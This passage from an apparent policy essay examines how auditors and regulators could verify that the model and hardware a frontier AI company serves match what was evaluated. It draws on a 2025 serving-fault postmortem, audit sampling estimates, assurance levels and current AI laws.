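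A hardwired digital chip should be easier to imitate, but taps can record less from it. Neither a tap nor a guarantee processor can record base weights that are already in the chip, whereas weights loaded onto GPUs from outside become part of the evidence. If the whole model fits on one chip, as Llama 3.1 8B does on Taalas's HC1, taps between chips would have no intermediate results to capture either. The verifier would then depend almost entirely on re-running the answers.

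Memory wipes are also designed for conventional memory. Nobody can overwrite a hardwired chip's base weights, and wiping a phase-change chip would erase its model, which would be slightly different after reprogramming. To check a declared workload with power meters, a verifier needs an estimate of how much electricity it should use on a particular cluster. Baker and colleagues list such estimates as an open problem, and each new type of chip would need its own.

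Whistleblowing and interviews don't depend on which chip the service runs on. For example, an engineer who knows that the company switched models in April can report the change.

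## Auditing deployed frontier models

Engineers can report a switch after it happens, but an audit should detect one without relying on their reports. To plan the audit, the auditor has to know which chips run the models that the public uses. The companies behind the main frontier models have published some of this information.

### Which chips serve the public

Anthropic (2026) says it trains and runs Claude on Trainium chips, TPUs and NVIDIA GPUs, and matches each workload to the chips that suit it best. Customers can use Claude directly or through Amazon Bedrock, Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft Foundry. Google also lists Claude, along with Gemini, among the models trained and served on TPUs (Vahdat and Lohmeyer, 2025, *Announcing Ironwood TPUs General Availability and new Axion VMs*).

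Anthropic may next serve customers from AMD's GPUs. In *AMD to supply Anthropic with 2 gigawatts of Instinct MI450 GPUs*, James (2026) reported in July that Anthropic was already using an earlier AMD chip, the MI355X, though possibly only for research. The first gigawatt of MI450s should arrive in the first half of 2027.

Such changes can now happen quickly. Downing (2026) reports in *Anthropic says Claude Mythos Preview cut AMD MI355X onboarding* that Claude Mythos Preview got prompt processing for one model working on the MI355X in about three days. The software work could previously take up to 12 months. Prompt processing is only the stage in which a model reads its input, so a complete move would take longer. Even so, an auditor's list of a company's hardware could go out of date from one month to the next.

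In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark, a coding model that runs on Cerebras chips. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI launches GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark on Cerebras chips* calls it the company's first production deployment outside its core NVIDIA systems. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Debuts First Model Using Chips From Nvidia Rival Cerebras* (2026) describes the model as a faster but less powerful version of OpenAI's existing Codex software. OpenAI (2026) had announced a month earlier that it would add 750 megawatts of Cerebras computing to its platform.

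Codex-Spark had its own name, so customers could tell that they weren't getting the full model. In August, Cerebras (2026) announced that it was powering an "Ultrafast" tier of GPT-5.6 Sol, up to 14 times as fast as the standard tier. One model name now covers both tiers, which presumably run on different hardware. Cerebras, the supplier, says the two have "the same intelligence", but this is a claim of equivalent behaviour and doesn't establish whether both tiers use bit-for-bit identical weights.

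More kinds of chips are coming. In June, OpenAI unveiled Jalapeño, an inference chip it developed with Broadcom in nine months and plans to deploy at gigawatt scale.

Some copies of Claude also run outside any public cloud. *AWS and Anthropic bring frontier AI to customers' on-premises environments* (Wheatley, 2026) describes a service announced on 2 December that puts Claude in customers' own data centres, on Trainium chips or NVIDIA GPUs. AWS operates the machines, but neither AWS nor Anthropic can see the customer's prompts. An auditor who wanted to re-run a sample of real answers would therefore have to get it from the customer.

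### Three faults on a mixed service

The most detailed public record of what can go wrong on such a service comes from September 2025. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* explains why Claude's answers had got worse over the previous weeks. Anthropic was already using three kinds of chip and aimed for the same quality on all of them. Three faults overlapped:

| Fault | Where it occurred | Claude models affected | Share of requests |
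|---|---|---|---|
| Misrouting | Servers set up for very long inputs; chip type not stated | Sonnet 4 | 0.8% at first, 16% in the worst hour |
| Corrupted output | TPU servers | Opus 4.1, Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 | Not stated |
| Compiler bug | TPU servers | Haiku 3.5; possibly Opus 3 and Sonnet 4 | Not stated |

On 5 August, Anthropic's system began misrouting some Sonnet 4 requests to servers configured for an upcoming context window of a million tokens, and users got worse answers. On 29 August, a routine load-balancing change sent many more ordinary requests to those servers. By the time Anthropic corrected the routing on 4 September, about 30% of people using its coding tool, Claude Code, had had at least one message misrouted. Some had a much worse experience than others because the routing was "sticky": once the wrong server had answered a user, it was likely to answer the follow-up questions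 too.

The corrupted output started on 25 August with a wrong setting on the TPU servers. A speed optimisation occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should have been very unlikely. An answer to an English question could contain a Thai word, and generated code could have obvious syntax errors. Anthropic reversed the change on 2 September.

Anthropic had noticed a symptom of the compiler bug in December 2024, when its TPU software sometimes dropped the most probable token, even at temperature zero, where the service should always choose it. The model computed probabilities in a 16-bit format, but the compiler, which translates the model's code into TPU instructions, converted some operations to 32 bits for speed, so steps that should have agreed on the top token were comparing slightly different numbers.

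Suppose, for example, that the top token has a probability of 0.4012, which the 16-bit format stores as about 0.4004. If one step computes the maximum in 32 bits as 0.4012, and the next searches for a 16-bit value at least that large, it finds none and the top token is lost.

Anthropic worked around the problem in December. In late August 2025, it rewrote the code to fix the precision mismatch and removed the workaround, which had been hiding a different bug. The TPUs used an approximate method to find the most probable tokens faster, and this method returned completely wrong results for certain batch sizes and model configurations. The bug's appearance depended on which operations ran before or after it, and even on whether debugging tools were on, so the same prompt could work once and fail the next time. Anthropic switched back to an exact method and accepted a small loss of efficiency.

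### Why nobody noticed sooner

Users began complaining in early August, but Anthropic couldn't distinguish the first complaints from the usual ones. It opened an investigation only late in the month. Anthropic was already running benchmarks and safety evaluations, and trying changes on small groups of users first. These checks missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake and still gets the right answer.

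Privacy rules also limited which conversations engineers could read, making it hard for them to find examples to reproduce. Since each fault had different symptoms on different platforms, the reports looked like random variation. When complaints jumped on 29 August, Anthropic didn't immediately connect them with that day's load-balancing change. It has since promised to run more sensitive evaluations continuously on the live service.

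Anthropic took about a month to find and correct the misrouting even though it had the weights, the logs and the source code, which is discouraging for an outside auditor.

### A fault or a substitution?

Anthropic blames the decline entirely on bugs and says it never lowers a model's quality to cope with demand. The technical detail makes that believable, but users could not confirm it. They might have seen much the same decline if a company had quietly moved 16% of requests to a cheaper model.

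Each existing check would have given the auditor only partial evidence. The two TPU faults were in the software around the weights, so a hash of the weights could have matched throughout. DiFR would probably have flagged a Thai word in an English answer, but it couldn't have identified the cause. If the hash matches but the outputs don't, the auditor has reason to suspect a fault or a changed setting. Deployment records and interviews can then help show whether the change was intentional.

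The misrouting is harder to classify because Anthropic doesn't say whether the long-context servers held the same weights. Even if they did, a regulator that approved the whole configuration in March could reasonably say that some users weren't getting the approved system. A fault can affect safety as much as a substitution, though it deserves a different penalty.

The same episode shows why the results of auditing one deployment may not hold for another. Misrouting affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first, but it peaked at 0.18% on Amazon Bedrock and stayed below 0.0004% on Google's Vertex AI. If an auditor had drawn 300 independent answers from one of these deployments and could recognise every misrouted one, the chance of finding at least one would have been about 91% at the initial rate, 42% on Bedrock at its peak and at most about 0.1% on Vertex AI. The TPU faults didn't affect the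 outside platforms, so an auditor who tested only there would have missed them however large the sample.

Sticky routing also violates the formula's assumption that samples are independent. An auditor who sent all 300 prompts in one session might have seen no misrouted answers, or almost all misrouted answers.

### What an auditor can check now

Anyone can send prompts to a public service and compare the answers with earlier ones. Statistical tests help, but they are less reliable when the service routes prompts to different models. Anthropic acknowledges that users today can't check which model answered them. It notes that a separate routing service might swap the model to save money, or an attacker might alter the answer on its way to the user. AI companies therefore have their own reasons to want better evidence of which model ran.

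Auditors with a contract can see more, and their access is improving. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, was getting employee-like access. Anthropic also works with SecureBio and Accenture. With such access, an auditor could in principle read deployment logs, ask engineers which versions ran on which chips, and compare their answers. This relies on complete logs and honest staff, but a false account would have to be consistent across many records and people.

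METR's first results show the limits of such access. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, not which model the company serves to the public. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors. METR was free to disclose the redactions and publish its main conclusions about risk, but outsiders can't fully check the reasoning.

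Where companies offer attested deployments, these could provide evidence that doesn't depend on staff. The on-premises version of Claude uses Amazon's Nitro system to keep AWS's operators away from customers' data, but this doesn't identify the weights. Google's TPU 8tx may eventually help with TPUs.

Auditors can also run the evaluation itself inside a TEE, which hides the tests from the company and the model from the auditor. Brundage and colleagues report that Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried this on NVIDIA H100s with software from OpenMined, a group that develops privacy tools, but only with small systems that weren't in production.

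### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues use four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to describe how much an audit can establish. Their cost estimates are rough, and their dates for the upper levels assume large investments soon after January 2026.

| Level | Time and access | Evidence on the deployed model | Estimated cost | Ready |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; interface access to several versions | Mainly the company's statements | $300,000 to $600,000 | Already |
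| AAL-2, moderate | Months; internal documents, sample logs and staff interviews | Statistical signatures of the audited and deployed models | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; full access to all models | Continuous monitoring and cryptographic records | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; full access, with surprise inspections | Hardware attestation and inspection of weights and settings | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027 |

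"Frontier AI Auditing", published in January 2026, recommends AI Assurance Level 1 (AAL-1) for now as a minimum for all frontier AI, and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. It describes AAL-3 and AAL-4 as not yet technically or organisationally feasible.

The first two levels are better at finding carelessness than fraud. An AAL-2 auditor assumes that the sampled systems are representative and that the company isn't actively deceiving anyone. The 2025 faults are a good reason to doubt the first assumption even when the company is honest. AAL-3 should catch most concealment, though it could still miss tampering in the hardware supply chain. AAL-4 is meant to withstand determined cheating, even by a state. It would include paying whistleblowers who reveal undeclared computing and breaking open sample chips to look for tampering.

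Brundage and colleagues also warn about "portfolio blindness", in which an audit covers a company's flagship service but misses a riskier system elsewhere. Their examples include versions adapted for particular customers and weights transferred to a customer's data centre, as in the new on-premises service. They want audit findings to state their assumptions and to expire automatically when one stops being true. For a service that runs on several types of chip, those assumptions would have to include the hardware and number format on each platform, since a finding about the NVIDIA version may not hold for the Cerebras version.

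### What the law requires

Existing AI laws rely mostly on documents, evaluations and incident reports. The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and keep technical documentation up to date. The European Commission can also demand access to a model and evaluate it. Developers can show compliance by following a voluntary code of practice published in 2025. Under the code, they update their safety report on a model when its capabilities change materially. A company that moved its model to another chip and saw no change in behaviour would probably not have to report the move.

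California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires developers to publish a report when they deploy a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an existing one. A 4-bit copy might arguably count as substantially modified, but the same weights on a new chip almost certainly wouldn't. The law also forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk, which might cover a company that knowingly misled the public about having tested the model it serves. New York's RAISE Act, signed that December, also requires published safety plans and incident reports.

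None of these texts, as first adopted, appears to explicitly require proof that the deployed model is the one that was evaluated, or a report of every change of hardware or quantisation. Amendments or official guidance could add such a requirement. A regulator can still ask about these changes during an investigation, but it must first suspect a problem.

Proposals and pledges in Washington don't clearly fill the gap either. The Chip Security Act would do little to identify models. In the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Anthropic mentions in its October update, companies pledged to work with outside auditors or evaluators. That pledge should make audits more common, but it is much weaker than a duty to show auditors which model is running.

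### Should companies have to prove it?

The case for a duty starts with the evaluations companies already do. A safety test protects the public only while its results apply to the system people are using. Quantisation sometimes damages safety training, and ordinary engineering changes can alter a model's answers for weeks before anyone finds the cause. These changes will probably become more frequent as new chips become easier to adopt. Users can't detect most of them, but the company knows about at least the deliberate ones.

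A law could require a company to report, or at least record, each model version it serves, along with the version's hash, number format and chip type. A stricter law could require the company to prove that those versions produced the answers the public received. Most of the objections are much stronger against the stricter law.

FlashProve takes too much computation to run on every answer, so the usual proposal is to prove only a sample. Proving one request in 10,000 would add less than 1% to the computing bill. A service with a million requests a day would collect 300 proofs in three days, enough for a 95% chance of catching a substitution that affected 1% of requests. However, the proofs don't cover commercial services, because FlashProve handles only short requests and a whole-number version of the model.

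Audits and record-keeping cost far less. An AAL-2 audit would cost about 0.1% of the $8.9 billion that Anthropic reportedly spent on computing in the first half of 2026, even if it cost ten times the million dollars that Brundage and colleagues estimate. The paperwork could be a bigger burden, since a large service may have dozens of model variants a day. A regulator would be better off inspecting a tamper-evident log when it needs to than receiving a notice about each variant.

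Companies also object that these records would reveal trade secrets. A competitor could learn a lot about a company's costs from a full account of which chips serve which customers, and Anthropic takes such risks seriously, as METR's redacted report shows. But a company can show the records to an auditor without publishing them. Brundage and colleagues compare this to company mergers, where a separate team examines a rival's confidential files under strict rules. This answers the objection fairly well for a regulator, but the public would still have to take the auditor's word.

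Dependence on chip makers is the hardest objection to answer. If a law required hardware attestation, the regulator would have to trust NVIDIA, Google or Amazon, and companies would have a reason to avoid chips that lack it, including some that compete with NVIDIA's. Legislators could avoid both problems by specifying what a company must show and letting it choose between attestation, re-running samples and cryptographic proofs. But a company may choose the method least likely to expose it, so the regulator would have to set a minimum standard for each. Where no method yet works well on a chip, legislators would have to either accept weaker evidence or bar frontier models from running on it.

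It therefore already seems justified to require companies to keep accurate records of model versions and hardware. If every company also had to prove which model ran in each deployment, some honest ones couldn't yet produce the evidence. A company could still falsify its records, but they would give auditors specific claims to test and make false claims easier to punish.
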